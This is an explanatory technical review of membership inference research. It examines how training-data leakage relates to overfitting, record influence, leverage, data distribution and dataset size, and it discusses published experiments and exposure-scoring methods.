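The proof that leakage doesn't require overfitting assumes a dishonest supplier of training software who wants to expose its customers' data. For every training record, the software uses three secret keys to compute three extra inputs, each with a random-looking label, and trains the model on these too. Anyone who holds the keys can recompute the three inputs for a record and query the model with them. If the model returns all three expected labels, the record was almost certainly in the training data. With ten classes, a non-member would pass this test by luck about once in 1,000 tries.

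Yeom and colleagues built this into image classifiers. With large enough networks, the membership advantage was at least 0.9 on both MNIST, where the gap between training and test accuracy was under 2 points, and CIFAR-10, where the gap was at least 46 points. Test accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

In this experiment, each training record changed the model's output for a different input. The generalization gap can miss this effect because it reflects how training on a record changes the output for that record. The effect still changes the decision boundary, so the example fits the boundary explanation better than the overfitting one. Honest software doesn't leak records this way, however, so the experiment leaves open whether ordinary models leak without overfitting.

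Yeom and colleagues also discuss "influence", but they mean the influence of a feature on the model's output, not that of a training record on the model. It matters for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a patient's record and tries to work out a missing feature, such as a genetic variant. Suppose the feature has two equally likely values, and switching between them changes the model's prediction by τ. If the model's errors have standard deviation σ₁ on training data and σ₂ on new data, the attacker does better on members than on non-members by

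Φ(τ / 2σ₁) − Φ(τ / 2σ₂).

The attacker's advantage is zero when the feature has no influence, because the attacker can only guess. It returns to zero when the influence is very large, because the attacker then succeeds on everybody. Neither result shows whether a single record moves the decision boundary.

### Exposed records in models that generalise well

Long and colleagues looked for leaks in honestly trained models with almost no gap. They reasoned that an attacker cannot tell whether a record was in the training data if a similar record would have affected the model in the same way. They therefore attacked only records with few neighbours:

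1. Train reference models on random samples of the attacker's own data.
2. Describe each candidate record by these models' outputs just before the final conversion to probabilities. Two records are neighbours if their descriptions are close, even if their raw features differ.
3. Keep the records that should have fewer than 0.1 neighbours, on average, in the target's training set.
4. Compare the target model's loss on the record with the losses of reference models that trained without it. Guess "member" if a loss that low would occur less than 1% of the time among the reference models.

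Each record was tested on 100 target models, exactly half of which had been trained on it. The Cancer data are measurements of breast-tumour cells. The false positive rates below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Data | Training / test accuracy | Records attacked | Precision | Members detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% / 85% | 13 of 20,000 | 73.9% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
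| Cancer | 95% / 94% | 5 of 200 | 88.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| MNIST | 99% / 98% | 16 of 20,000 | 93.4% | 73.9% | 5.3% |

On MNIST, the correctness rule would have an average advantage of about 0.01. On the 16 selected images, the attack had an advantage of 0.69, and with a stricter threshold it still detected 24% of members with no false positives in 800 trials. The other two results are much weaker, with advantages of about 0.03, and the Cancer result rests on eight correct detections. The selection method also picked fewer than one record in a thousand on Adult and MNIST, though Long and colleagues say it misses some vulnerable records.

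Two further experiments on MNIST help to separate leakage from the accuracy gap. After a tenth of the usual training, accuracy was 97% on training data and 96% on new data, still a gap of about one point. But the attack detected only 6% of members, compared with 74% after full training. The selected images differed between the two cases, so the comparison is imperfect. The other experiment used L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and usually reduces overfitting. Under a looser selection rule, the number of vulnerable images fell from 52 to one. With training and test accuracy both at 99%, the attack still detected that image in 55% of the models that had trained on it. For a stronger penalty, the paper gives conflicting detection rates of 4% and 34%.

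Long and colleagues also detected some records without querying them. They searched for other inputs on which the presence of the target record almost always raised the probability of its class, then combined the evidence from many such queries. For one person in the Adult data, the direct attack never reached the required confidence, but the indirect attack detected 14% of cases, only seven of 50 models, with no false accusations. On MNIST, the useful queries looked like random noise. These models leaked through their outputs on other inputs, as in the dishonest-trainer example, but nobody had tampered with the training.

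Some of the vulnerable MNIST images were 8s written at unusual angles. Such images may help a model recognise similar digits in new data, so their influence is not only the harmful kind usually meant by overfitting. Long and colleagues conclude that a record's "unique influence" causes leakage, and they treat overfitting as a special case of that influence.

Even so, models that generalise well overall can strongly overfit individual records, as these did. For one of the MNIST images, every reference model trained on it gave the correct class a high probability, and every reference model trained without it gave that class a low probability. The overall gap between training and test accuracy stays small because there are so few of these images. Even if a training set of 10,000 contained all 16, and the model would have misclassified every one of them without training on them, they would add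 only 0.16 percentage points to the gap.

### How closely does leakage follow the gap?

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) compared leakage across training methods in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*. They trained a DenseNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and a simpler network on Purchase100. They attacked each model using the model's loss on a record or the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

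Besides L2 regularisation, they tried early stopping, which ends training before the model overfits badly, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards less than 100% confidence in the correct class, and training with differential privacy, where a smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. The tables give advantage in percentage points so that it can be compared with the gap.

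**CIFAR-10, DenseNet**

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | AUC | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.97% | 87.91% | 12.06 | 60.27% | 22.07 |
| Early stopping | 99.97% | 87.93% | 12.04 | 60.21% | 21.96 |
| L2, weak (0.0005) | 99.99% | 91.46% | 8.53 | 57.11% | 19.13 |
| L2, medium (0.001) | 99.95% | 89.61% | 10.34 | 58.07% | 20.52 |
| L2, strong (0.005) | 60.35% | 59.71% | 0.64 | 50.06% | 0.82 |
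| Weak L2 and 25% dropout | 99.85% | 91.78% | 8.07 | 56.00% | 15.44 |
| Weak L2 and 50% dropout | 91.97% | 84.89% | 7.08 | 53.61% | 7.52 |
| Label smoothing | 99.99% | 86.47% | 13.52 | 67.33% | 37.04 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 4.95) | 59.51% | 59.55% | −0.04 | 50.00% | 0.53 |

**Purchase100**

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | AUC | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
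| Standard | 97.76% | 87.54% | 10.22 | 57.27% | 13.86 |
| Early stopping | 96.88% | 89.58% | 7.30 | 55.07% | 10.40 |
| L2, weak (0.0005) | 94.91% | 89.34% | 5.57 | 53.25% | 7.26 |
| L2, medium (0.001) | 92.63% | 88.37% | 4.26 | 52.22% | 4.87 |
| L2, strong (0.005) | 77.76% | 76.16% | 1.60 | 50.92% | 1.73 |
| Weak L2 and 25% dropout | 90.02% | 87.14% | 2.88 | 51.87% | 3.70 |
| Weak L2 and 50% dropout | 86.52% | 84.45% | 2.07 | 51.44% | 2.46 |
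| Label smoothing | 99.15% | 88.52% | 10.63 | 59.43% | 16.43 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 2.38) | 61.71% | 61.21% | 0.50 | 50.36% | 0.70 |

Despite the paper's title, these results support the overfitting explanation rather well. On both datasets, the nine models rank in the same order by gap, AUC and advantage. But the order does not hold across network designs. ResNet-18, a much larger network, had the widest gap on CIFAR-10, at 16.47 points, but its advantage of 28.31 was well below that of the DenseNet with label smoothing.

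The accuracy gap alone does not determine how much a model leaks. On Purchase100 the advantage was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the gap, but on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing it was 2.7 times the gap. Label smoothing widened the CIFAR-10 gap by only 1.5 points over standard training but raised the advantage by 15 points. Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's predictions on training records. Such a pattern can reveal that a record was in the training set without changing the predicted class, so the accuracy gap does not reflect it. Increasing dropout from 25% to 50% narrowed the gap by one point and halved the advantage.

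Khalil and colleagues then examined the CIFAR-10 model with 25% dropout, which had the best test accuracy. They plotted the network's internal representation of each member that the loss attack detected at a false positive rate of 1%, using two dimensions. These images lay mostly at the edges of their class's cluster. They included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large sky and a horse with a rider. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision often highlighted the net or the rider, whereas for typical images they highlighted the animal or vehicle. This fits the idea that the model had learned the detected images by their unusual features.

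I would treat this part as suggestive, because the two-dimensional plot can distort distances and the paper does not count how many images at the edges were safe. It also calls the exposed images noisy in one place and suggests in another that noisy images may resist attack. A more serious problem is that the paper selects its "vulnerable" images by low loss, which Carlini and colleagues found to be an unreliable sign of membership on CIFAR-10. Khalil and colleagues do not report how many members their attack detected at a 1% false positive rate, so some of these images may be ones any model would classify confidently.

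This model was also still overfitting. It classified 99.85% of its training images correctly and 91.78% of new ones, so the correctness rule alone would have an advantage of 8 points, about half of the 15.44 observed. The study covers two datasets and three network designs. Its attacks don't use shadow models, so LiRA, which does, might find considerably more leakage.

The paper's defence does not lower the floor on leakage. When someone queries a record, the defence blends the model's scores with those typical of the predicted class, more strongly if the record is unusual. On the 25% dropout model, this cut the attacker's advantage from 15.44 to 7.73 points and left accuracy unchanged. An attacker who ignored the scores and used the correctness rule would therefore still have an advantage of 8.07 points.

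### An average and its parts

A result that Yeom and colleagues take from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how the gap relates to boundary sensitivity. Take a training set, replace one record with a fresh one from the same population, and retrain. The old record is now a non-member, so its expected loss under the new model is the expected loss on new data. Its expected loss under the original model is the expected loss on training data. Averaged over all records and training sets, the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. If the loss counts wrong predictions, this becomes

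gap = average of (probability of classifying a record correctly when it is in the training data − probability when it is not).

The part in brackets is a record's memorisation score, which measures boundary sensitivity at the record's own position. The gap is the average of these scores, so the gap and boundary sensitivity are not rival causes. The pneumonia patient who is alone in her leaf contributes to both, because the tree classifies her correctly only if it trained on her.

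Averaging loses information about individual records. In a training set of 10,000, a gap of one point could mean that every record has a 1% chance of changing from wrong to right when the model trains on it. It could also mean that 100 records are certain to change and the other 9,900 are unaffected. The correctness rule has the same small advantage in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who knows how each record behaves can determine the membership of those 100 records with certainty.

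Song and Mittal found the expected link between overfitting and leakage when they compared classes within a model. They estimated each record's probability of being a member from the model's output. Across the 100 classes of a Texas100 model, the class's average estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with its generalisation gap. They also retrained the model without individual records, and found that records with higher estimates tended to have a larger effect on the model. Some of this second relationship is built in, because the estimate and the measured effect both use the original model's output on the same record.

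Saying that the 2018 trees were overfitted is therefore largely the same as saying that single records moved their boundaries. Truex and colleagues also claim that the data distribution determines how sensitive the boundary is. Their experiments did not test this claim, because they neither varied the data while holding the gap between training and test accuracy fixed nor measured each record's effect directly.

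## How do a record's influence and its place in the data combine?

In simple models, we can work out exactly how a record's influence depends on the data distribution. The simplest case is a published average, which has no labels or decision boundary, so a record's effect depends only on where it lies among the others. In linear regression, the effect also depends on how surprising the record's label is.

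### A published average

Suppose a hospital takes 5,000 measurements from each of 1,000 patients, such as which genetic variants they carry, and publishes the average of each measurement. Someone who has one person's measurements wants to know whether that person was among the 1,000. Homer and colleagues studied essentially this problem in genomics.

Consider a single measurement, with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the population. The average over n patients varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of σ/√n. If this patient's value is x and she takes the place of a random patient, the expected average moves by (x − μ)/n. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the shift in standard deviations:

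shift = (x − μ) / (σ√n).

If her value is two standard deviations above the mean and n is 1,000, the shift is 0.06 standard deviations, far too small to notice. But the attacker has 5,000 measurements. If they are independent of each other, the squared shifts add up to

m = D²/n, where D² = the sum over all features of ((x − μ)/σ)².

D is the Mahalanobis distance, a record's distance from the mean measured in units of the data's own spread. (When features are correlated, the general definition also corrects for the correlations.) Azize and Basu (2025), in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, call m the record's leakage score. They prove that when the numbers of features and records are both large, m alone determines how well the best possible attack does:

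advantage = Φ(√m/2) − Φ(−√m/2) = 2Φ(√m/2) − 1

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √m).

The two forms of the advantage are equal because the normal curve is symmetric. The TPR formula is the one given earlier for LiRA, with d = √m.

For a typical patient, each squared term in D² averages 1, so D² is about the number of features, and m is about the number of features divided by the number of records.

| Features | Records | Typical m | Advantage | TPR at FPR 1% |
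|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.74 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 2% |

For each feature, the best attack measures how far the patient and the published average each deviate from the population mean. It multiplies the two deviations, divides by the feature's variance, and adds up the results across all features. A high total means the published averages are shifted from the population means towards the patient. The attacker needs to know the population's means and variances, or estimate them from other people's records.

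Azize and Basu checked the formulas by simulating 1,000 games for each of three target records, using 1,000 records with 5,000 yes-or-no features each. The simulated attacks closely followed the predicted curves. The most exposed target had the rarer value of every feature, which gave m = 7.75. A randomly drawn target had m = 5.61. The least exposed target had the more common value of every feature, which gave m = 3.42, an advantage of about 0.64. Even this target was exposed because a person either has a variant or does not, so nobody can be close to the average on thousands of such features.

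### Why raw spread cannot cause leakage by itself

Suppose every feature in the hospital's data were twice as spread out. The patient's distance from the mean and every standard deviation would double, so D² and m would stay the same. Her record would move the average twice as far, but the average would also vary twice as much without her.

Truex and colleagues used the in-class standard deviation to describe their datasets. Scaling all the data by the same factor changes that number but not how much a published average leaks. It also has no effect on two of their four kinds of model, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours. A decision tree would make the same splits at scaled thresholds, and each record would keep the same nearest neighbours.

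The average of D² over the population equals the number of features, whatever the distribution's shape. For a published average, the mean of m therefore depends only on the numbers of features and records, while the distribution affects how m varies between people. In a population with a few extreme outliers, those few are the most exposed. If the hospital removes them, the standard deviations shrink and everyone else's distance grows. Azize and Basu use this to explain the "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the most exposed records exposes others that had seemed safe.

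Spread does matter when something else sets a fixed scale. One example is noise. If the hospital adds random noise to each published average, equivalent to an independent error with standard deviation γ in every patient's value, the variance σ² in the denominator of D² becomes σ² + γ². The same noise then protects tightly clustered data better than widely spread data. In the simulations, noise with γ = 0.5 cut the most exposed target's m from 7.75 to 3.74, and γ = 1 cut it to 1.47. (A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so noise of that size roughly doubles the variance.)

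In a classifier, the spread of records within each class can also be judged relative to the distance between classes. If the records within each class spread out while the class means stay fixed, the classes overlap more and the labels become harder to predict. The 2018 spread measure may have captured some of this, but it does not include the distance between classes.

### Sub-sampling and similar records

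The hospital could also compute its averages from a random share ρ of the patients, which, according to Azize and Basu, multiplies m by ρ. That formula overstates the leakage when m is large. With ρ = 0.1, a patient has a 90% chance of being left out of the calculation, in which case the published averages contain nothing about her. No attack can therefore have an advantage above 0.1, but the formula gives 0.34 for the target with m = 7.75.

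The correct advantage follows from the two possible cases. With probability ρ the sample includes her, and because the sample has only ρn records, her score within it is m/ρ. Otherwise the attacker learns nothing. The result is

advantage = ρ × (2Φ(√(m/ρ)/2) − 1).

The two formulas nearly agree when m is much smaller than ρ. The published formula would be right if the hospital drew a separate sample of patients for every feature. Azize and Basu report that their simulations fit the published formula, a result that is hard to reconcile with the limit of 0.1. Their broader conclusion that sub-sampling reduces leakage still holds.

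A further result bears on a question that Truex and colleagues left open, which is whether an attack detects the record itself or only something similar. Suppose the data contain one record but the attacker tests for another. Standardise the features and draw a line from the mean to each record, and let θ be the angle between the lines. The attack's advantage is then

2Φ(√m × |cos θ| / 2) − 1,

where m belongs to the record that is really in the data. With m = 5, the advantage is 0.74 for an exact match, 0.69 when cos θ is 0.9, and 0.42 when it is 0.5. An attacker with a slightly wrong copy of a patient's record therefore loses little. For the same reason, a patient who was not in the data may be mistaken for a member if somebody very like her was. The attack on an average detects a direction in the data, and it can identify a person only if few others lie in that direction.

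### From averages to training

At each step, gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, computes a gradient for every record in a small batch. A record's gradient gives the change in the weights that would alter the loss on that record fastest. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient. An attacker who sees the weights after every step can recover each average and test whether it includes the target's gradient. An attacker can have this access in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates.

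Azize and Basu tested this attack on a one-layer classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on the last layer of a small network for CIFAR-10. They estimated the mean and covariance of the gradients from 1,000 images and computed the Mahalanobis distance of every training image's gradient. They then attacked the images with the highest, middle and lowest distances, using one pass through the data in batches of 64.

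| Distance of the image's gradient | AUC, Fashion-MNIST | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Middle | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Lowest | 0.76 | 0.65 |

An older attack that does not correct for the gradients' covariance reached only 0.57 to 0.71 on the first dataset and 0.53 to 0.65 on the second. The ranking matches the theory's prediction, though it is based on three images per dataset. This attacker also has far more information than someone who queries a finished model. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 4,080 weights, each acting as a feature, and every average covers only 64 images.

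Azize and Basu suggest that the theory extends to finished models. With enough data, many fitted models behave like an average in which each record contributes its "influence function", the change it causes in the fitted weights. They leave the exact conditions for later work.

A record's gradient combines its place in the data with its label. In the last layer of a network, the gradient is the record's prediction error multiplied by its features, so it is large only if the error and the feature values are both large.

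### Linear regression

Suppose the hospital trains a linear regression model to predict how many days patients will stay from their age, blood pressure and other features, using the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. A patient's leverage, h, is how much the model's prediction for her would increase if it were retrained with her recorded stay one day longer. It depends only on the features. For a patient in the middle of the data, h is close to 0 because many similar patients also influence the prediction. For the only 97-year-old, h may be much higher. At the maximum, h = 1, the model fits the patient's stay exactly, whatever its length.

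Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start from a standard identity that connects the model trained with a record to the model trained without it. One can derive it as follows:

1. Train the model without the patient. Let r be her held-out residual, which is her actual stay minus the predicted one.
2. Imagine that her stay had been exactly as predicted. Adding her to the training data would then change nothing, because the model would already fit her perfectly.
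3. Her actual stay differs from that imaginary one by r. Each extra day moves her prediction by h, so adding her real record moves it by hr towards her actual stay.
4. The residual that remains after training on her is therefore

training residual = (1 − h) × held-out residual.

If the model without her is wrong by 3 days and her leverage is 0.04, adding her moves the prediction by 0.12 days and leaves a residual of 2.88. Her squared error falls from 9 to about 8.29. In general, the fall is

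loss gap = r² − (1 − h)²r² = r²(2h − h²),

which is about 2hr² when h is small. Both factors matter. A patient with extreme features but a predictable stay has a small r, so adding her hardly changes the model. A patient with a surprising stay but ordinary features has a small h, because the many patients like her outweigh her.

*Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) had already identified the same two quantities, held-out error and leverage, by studying how well noise in a model's weights protects one particular person in one particular dataset. For linear regression, the change a person causes in the weights is her held-out error multiplied by the square root of her leverage, when distances between weights are measured in a way that reflects the spread of the features. Wang describes this as the first link between leverage and differential privacy. Squaring the change and doubling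 the result gives the approximate loss gap above.

To connect leverage to the data distribution, Dorseuil and colleagues fix one record and treat the others as random draws. They assume that the features are normally distributed around zero and that the label is a linear function of them plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. With n records and p features, the leverage is then about D²/(n − p), where D is again the Mahalanobis distance. They call D² the population leverage. The expected loss gap is about

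2ε²D² / (n − p),

where ε is the record's structural error, the difference between its label and the value that the true relationship would give.

Take n − p = 1,000. A typical record with ε² = 1 and D² = 10 has an expected gap of 0.02. An outlier with ε² = 9 and D² = 40 has a gap of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. (Including the next term in the approximation lowers the outlier's figure to about 0.68 when σ is 1.)

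This makes part of the 2018 claim precise. A record's boundary sensitivity, or the equivalent for a model that predicts numbers, is hr, the distance by which the record moves the model's output at its own position. This sensitivity depends on the data distribution through h, so the two factors that Truex and colleagues named are not separate causes in this model.

The loss gap overstates how much easier the outlier is to detect, because its held-out residual also varies more from one training set to another. That variation has a standard deviation of about σ√(D²/(n − p)). Dividing the shift hr by it gives the separation d used earlier:

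d ≈ (|ε|/σ) × √(D²/(n − p)).

This holds when ε is large compared with the variation. With σ = 1, d is about 0.1 for the typical record and about 0.6 for the outlier, so a gap 36 times as large makes d only six times as large. At an FPR of 1%, the best loss-based attack would detect the typical record about 1% of the time, no better than guessing, and the outlier about 3% of the time.

For a published average, d = √(D²/n). When n is much larger than p, the regression formula differs only by the factor |ε|/σ, which measures how surprising the label is. In both cases, having many features relative to the number of records raises everyone's exposure.

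### Estimating the gap from one model

Most models have no exact formula for the effect of leaving a record out of training. Dorseuil and colleagues use two standard approximations, both of which need only the trained model.

At the end of training, the gradients of all the records cancel out. Removing one record upsets this balance, and the weights move until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the removed record's gradient, g, and on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the other records' gradients build up to resist the change. If a matrix H describes the curvature, the estimated rise in the loss on the removed record is

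gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

The **influence-function score** uses the curvature from all the records, including the one to be removed. The **Newton-step score** is more accurate because it uses only the curvature from the records that would remain. In linear regression with training residual e, the influence-function score is 2e²h and the Newton-step score is 2e²h/(1 − h). The table compares both scores with the exact gap for e = 1.

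| Leverage | Influence function | Newton step | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 | 99 |

The two scores agree for ordinary records. For records with very high leverage, both are too low, but the Newton step is much closer. The training residuals of these records are also the most misleading, because the model has already adjusted to fit them.

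**Logistic regression.** Here the model predicts the probability p̂ that the label y is 1, and the leverage h is how far p̂ would move in response to a small change in the record's own label. The influence-function score is

h × (y − p̂)² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

and the Newton-step score again divides this by 1 − h. The fraction simplifies to the odds against the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, the odds are 1 and the score is just h. At 10% the odds are 9, and at 99% they are about 0.01.

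Leverage in logistic regression also depends on how close a record is to the decision boundary. The formula for leverage contains the factor p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 where the model is 99% confident. Changing the label of a record deep inside its class's region therefore hardly changes the model's prediction for that record, unless its features are very unusual.

The last layer of most neural network classifiers is a logistic regression on the features computed by the earlier layers. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore apply the same scores to the last layer, with a matrix version for more than two classes. They treat the earlier layers as fixed, so the scores don't measure any effect a record had on the features.

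The curvature matrix can also help an attacker. The best attack in the linear-regression analysis uses only the loss, but that analysis assumes the attacker sees only the model's output. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the best possible attack on models trained by stochastic gradient descent needs the model's weights. Their attack uses the inverse of the curvature matrix, as these scores do.

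### Do the scores find the most exposed records?

Dorseuil and colleagues tested the four scores on eight combinations of dataset and model. For each, they trained 200 shadow models on random halves of the data and measured how often LiRA guessed each record's membership correctly. They took the 1% of records with the highest success rates as the most exposed. They then computed the scores from a single target model and checked what share of the most exposed records were in the top 5% by each score. Random selection would find 5% of them. The table shows averages over 16 target models.

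| Dataset and model | Loss | Size of gradient | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews), BERT, all layers trained | 28.2% | 5.3% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| SST-2, BERT, last layer only | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
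| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells), DINOv2, last layer only | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| Energy use of buildings, neural network | 12.5% | 14.6% | 39.6% | 33.3% |

At least one of the two new scores beat the loss in seven of the eight cases. The improvement is clear for the house-price network, both CIFAR datasets and BloodMNIST. For the fully trained BERT and ridge regression, it is much smaller than the variation between target models. The top 1% of the energy dataset is only about seven records, and the results there vary enormously.

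Even the clear improvements leave much unexplained. On CIFAR-100, each model trains on 25,000 images, so the most exposed 1% is about 250 images. The Newton-step score places about 92 of these among its 1,250 highest-ranked images, compared with about 59 for the loss. An auditor who relied on the score would miss most of the 250, and most of the images it flagged would not be among them.

The poor result for ridge regression is surprising, because that model is closest to the one in the theory. It probably arose because there was little leakage to predict. The house-price data have eight features, and each model trained on more than 8,000 records, so the formula above gives a typical d of about 0.03. At that level, LiRA's ranking of records is mostly chance. The theory does better at the top of the ranking, where the signal should be strongest. Among the 0.1% of records with the highest influence-function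 scores, 38% were also in LiRA's top 0.1%, compared with 6% when records were ranked by loss.

On BERT with only the last layer trained, the loss did slightly better than both new scores, and none of them was far above chance. Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the model had learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell. Ignoring the earlier layers cannot explain these results, because those layers were fixed. The BloodMNIST model also had fixed earlier layers, and it gave the best results of all.

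They report a ninth test in an appendix, and it is the more worrying failure. For a ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the loss found 22.1% of the most exposed images, the influence function 18.6% and the Newton step 18.3%. These differences are within the variation between models, but leverage did not help. The models leaked more than any others in the study, and LiRA's guesses were correct 83% of the time on average. Some of the models classified up to 99% of their training images correctly, and their leverage-based scores ranked the images in almost the same order as the loss did. The researchers also had to approximate the curvature matrix, which may have contributed to the failure. Leverage may therefore be least useful in models that have memorised nearly all their training data, which are also the models that leak most.

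The scores have little advantage over the loss outside the most exposed group. Across all the CIFAR-10 records, the Newton-step score has a rank correlation of 0.814 with LiRA's success rate, and the loss has 0.813. On the fully trained BERT, the loss has the higher correlation, at 0.47 against 0.39 for the score. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that most records have a success rate close to 50%, where the ranking is largely noise.

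The researchers found more direct support for the theory when they repeated the test on records that the target model had not trained on, adjusting the scores to estimate the effect of adding a record. On CIFAR-10, the loss alone then identified 74.6% of the most exposed records, compared with 53.7% when the model had trained on them. The identity for linear regression predicts a change in this direction. Training shrinks the error most for the records with the highest leverage, so the records that the model changed most to fit can have a low training loss. The Newton-step score improved from 62.8% to 78.8%.

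The scores fit other attacks less well, especially in regression. Dorseuil and colleagues compared them with the original attack by Shokri and colleagues and with RMIA, the attack introduced in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. They attribute the weaker fit to the scores estimating how a record's loss changes when it is left out of training, which is what LiRA measures. RMIA instead compares the target with other records that might have taken its place, and the attack by Shokri and colleagues learns its own rule from the shadow models' outputs. The scores still did better than the loss at finding the records most exposed to RMIA. Which records are most exposed therefore depends partly on the attack, so a theory of the loss gap describes only part of the risk.

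Extending the influence function to the whole network reduced its agreement with LiRA. On CIFAR-10, only 15% of the records in its top 1% were also in LiRA's top 1%, compared with 26% for the last-layer Newton step and 17% for the loss. It also took more than two hours per model instead of 30 seconds. The calculation worked only after heavy changes to the curvature matrix, so the result does not show that the earlier layers are irrelevant.

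### A rival score from the course of training

In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) predict exposure without calculating leverage. They measure the loss on each training record after every pass through the data, then compute the interquartile range of each record's losses, which is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They reason that outliers are harder to learn, so the loss on them falls later than the loss on other records.

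On CIFAR-10, they took the 250 images with the widest range, or 1% of the training set. LiRA identified 92% of these as members at an FPR of 0.1%. Their method also predicted which images LiRA would detect better than RMIA with two shadow models did. The 92% is not comparable with the figures from Dorseuil and colleagues, because many more images were detectable here. LiRA detected 2,435 of the 25,000 training images in the standard setup, so about 10% of randomly chosen images would have been among those detected.

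The range of the losses may work because it approximates the loss gap. Early in training, the model has hardly fitted an unusual record, so the loss on it is close to what it would be if the model had never trained on it. By the end, the loss is the ordinary training loss. A record whose loss starts high and ends low has probably changed the model itself, whereas the loss on a typical record falls early because the model learns the same thing from many similar records. Unlike the last-layer scores, the range also reflects changes in the earlier layers, but computing it requires information saved during training.

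## How do dataset size and the number of classes change the leakage?

In a published average or a linear regression, each person becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows. Tobaben and colleagues worked out how fast the risk of detection falls for a simple classifier, then compared the result with fine-tuned image classifiers. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large general dataset and adapts it to a smaller private one. It is common where labelled records are scarce, as sensitive records often are.

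### A classifier made from class averages

In the simple classifier, each record is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution around its class's true mean. The true means have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Training estimates each class's mean by averaging S records from that class. To classify a record, the classifier computes its inner product with each estimated mean (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers) and picks the class with the largest result. The last layer of a neural network similarly compares an image's features with one set of weights per class.

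The attacker submits a record x and sees its inner product with the estimated mean of its own class. If m is the true mean of that class, the separation d between the scores with and without the record follows in three steps:

1. When x takes the place of another record in its class, the estimated mean moves by (x − m)/S on average. The score moves by x·(x − m)/S.
2. The score also varies with the choice of the other records. Its standard deviation is √(xᵀΣx/S), where the matrix Σ describes how records in the class vary.
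3. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

d = k/√S, where k = |x·(x − m)| / √(xᵀΣx).

The record's own effect shrinks in proportion to S, but the variation that hides it shrinks as well, in proportion to √S. Leakage therefore falls only as 1/√S. When d is small, the formula for the true positive rate simplifies to

TPR − FPR ≈ φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR)) × k/√S,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Tobaben and colleagues write this in logarithms:

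log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log S − ½ Φ⁻¹(FPR)² + log(k/√(2π)).

The attacker's advantage over guessing follows a power law in S, the number of examples per class, which is a straight line with slope −½ on log-log axes. A hundred times as many examples per class therefore cuts that advantage by a factor of ten.

The term in FPR determines how much of the separation the attacker can use at a given FPR. TPR − FPR is about 0.18d at an FPR of 10%, 0.027d at 1% and 0.0034d at 0.1%. This difference falls more slowly than the FPR, so accusations become more reliable as the threshold gets stricter.

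The last term is the record's own contribution. Draw a line from the origin through the record. Then k is how far the record lies from its class mean along that line, measured in standard deviations of the class in the same direction. For a record with k = 10, the exact formula gives:

| Examples per class | d | TPR at FPR 10% | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 38.9% | 28.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 11.9% | 1.9 points |
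| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10.2% | 0.18 points |

The last step is close to the tenfold cut, but the first is about fifteenfold because the approximation is poor when d is as large as 1. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first step would be 44-fold, so measured slopes should be steeper than −½ at strict thresholds.

In the formula, k also depends on how spread out a class is relative to the length of its mean, which is fixed. Suppose a class varies equally in all of 400 directions, and let s be the typical distance of a record from its class mean. Then k is typically about 20 × s/√(1 + s²), which is 5 when s = 0.25 and 14 when s = 1. In a tight class, every record points in nearly the same direction as the class mean, so a query mostly returns what the records have in common. This supports part of the 2018 argument about varied classes.

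The square-root relationship does not require normally distributed data. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) proves that for any model computed from averages of the data, the best possible attack's advantage is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of records. Such models include linear regression with fewer features than records. The proof needs only mild conditions on the data and covers attackers who can see the model's weights.

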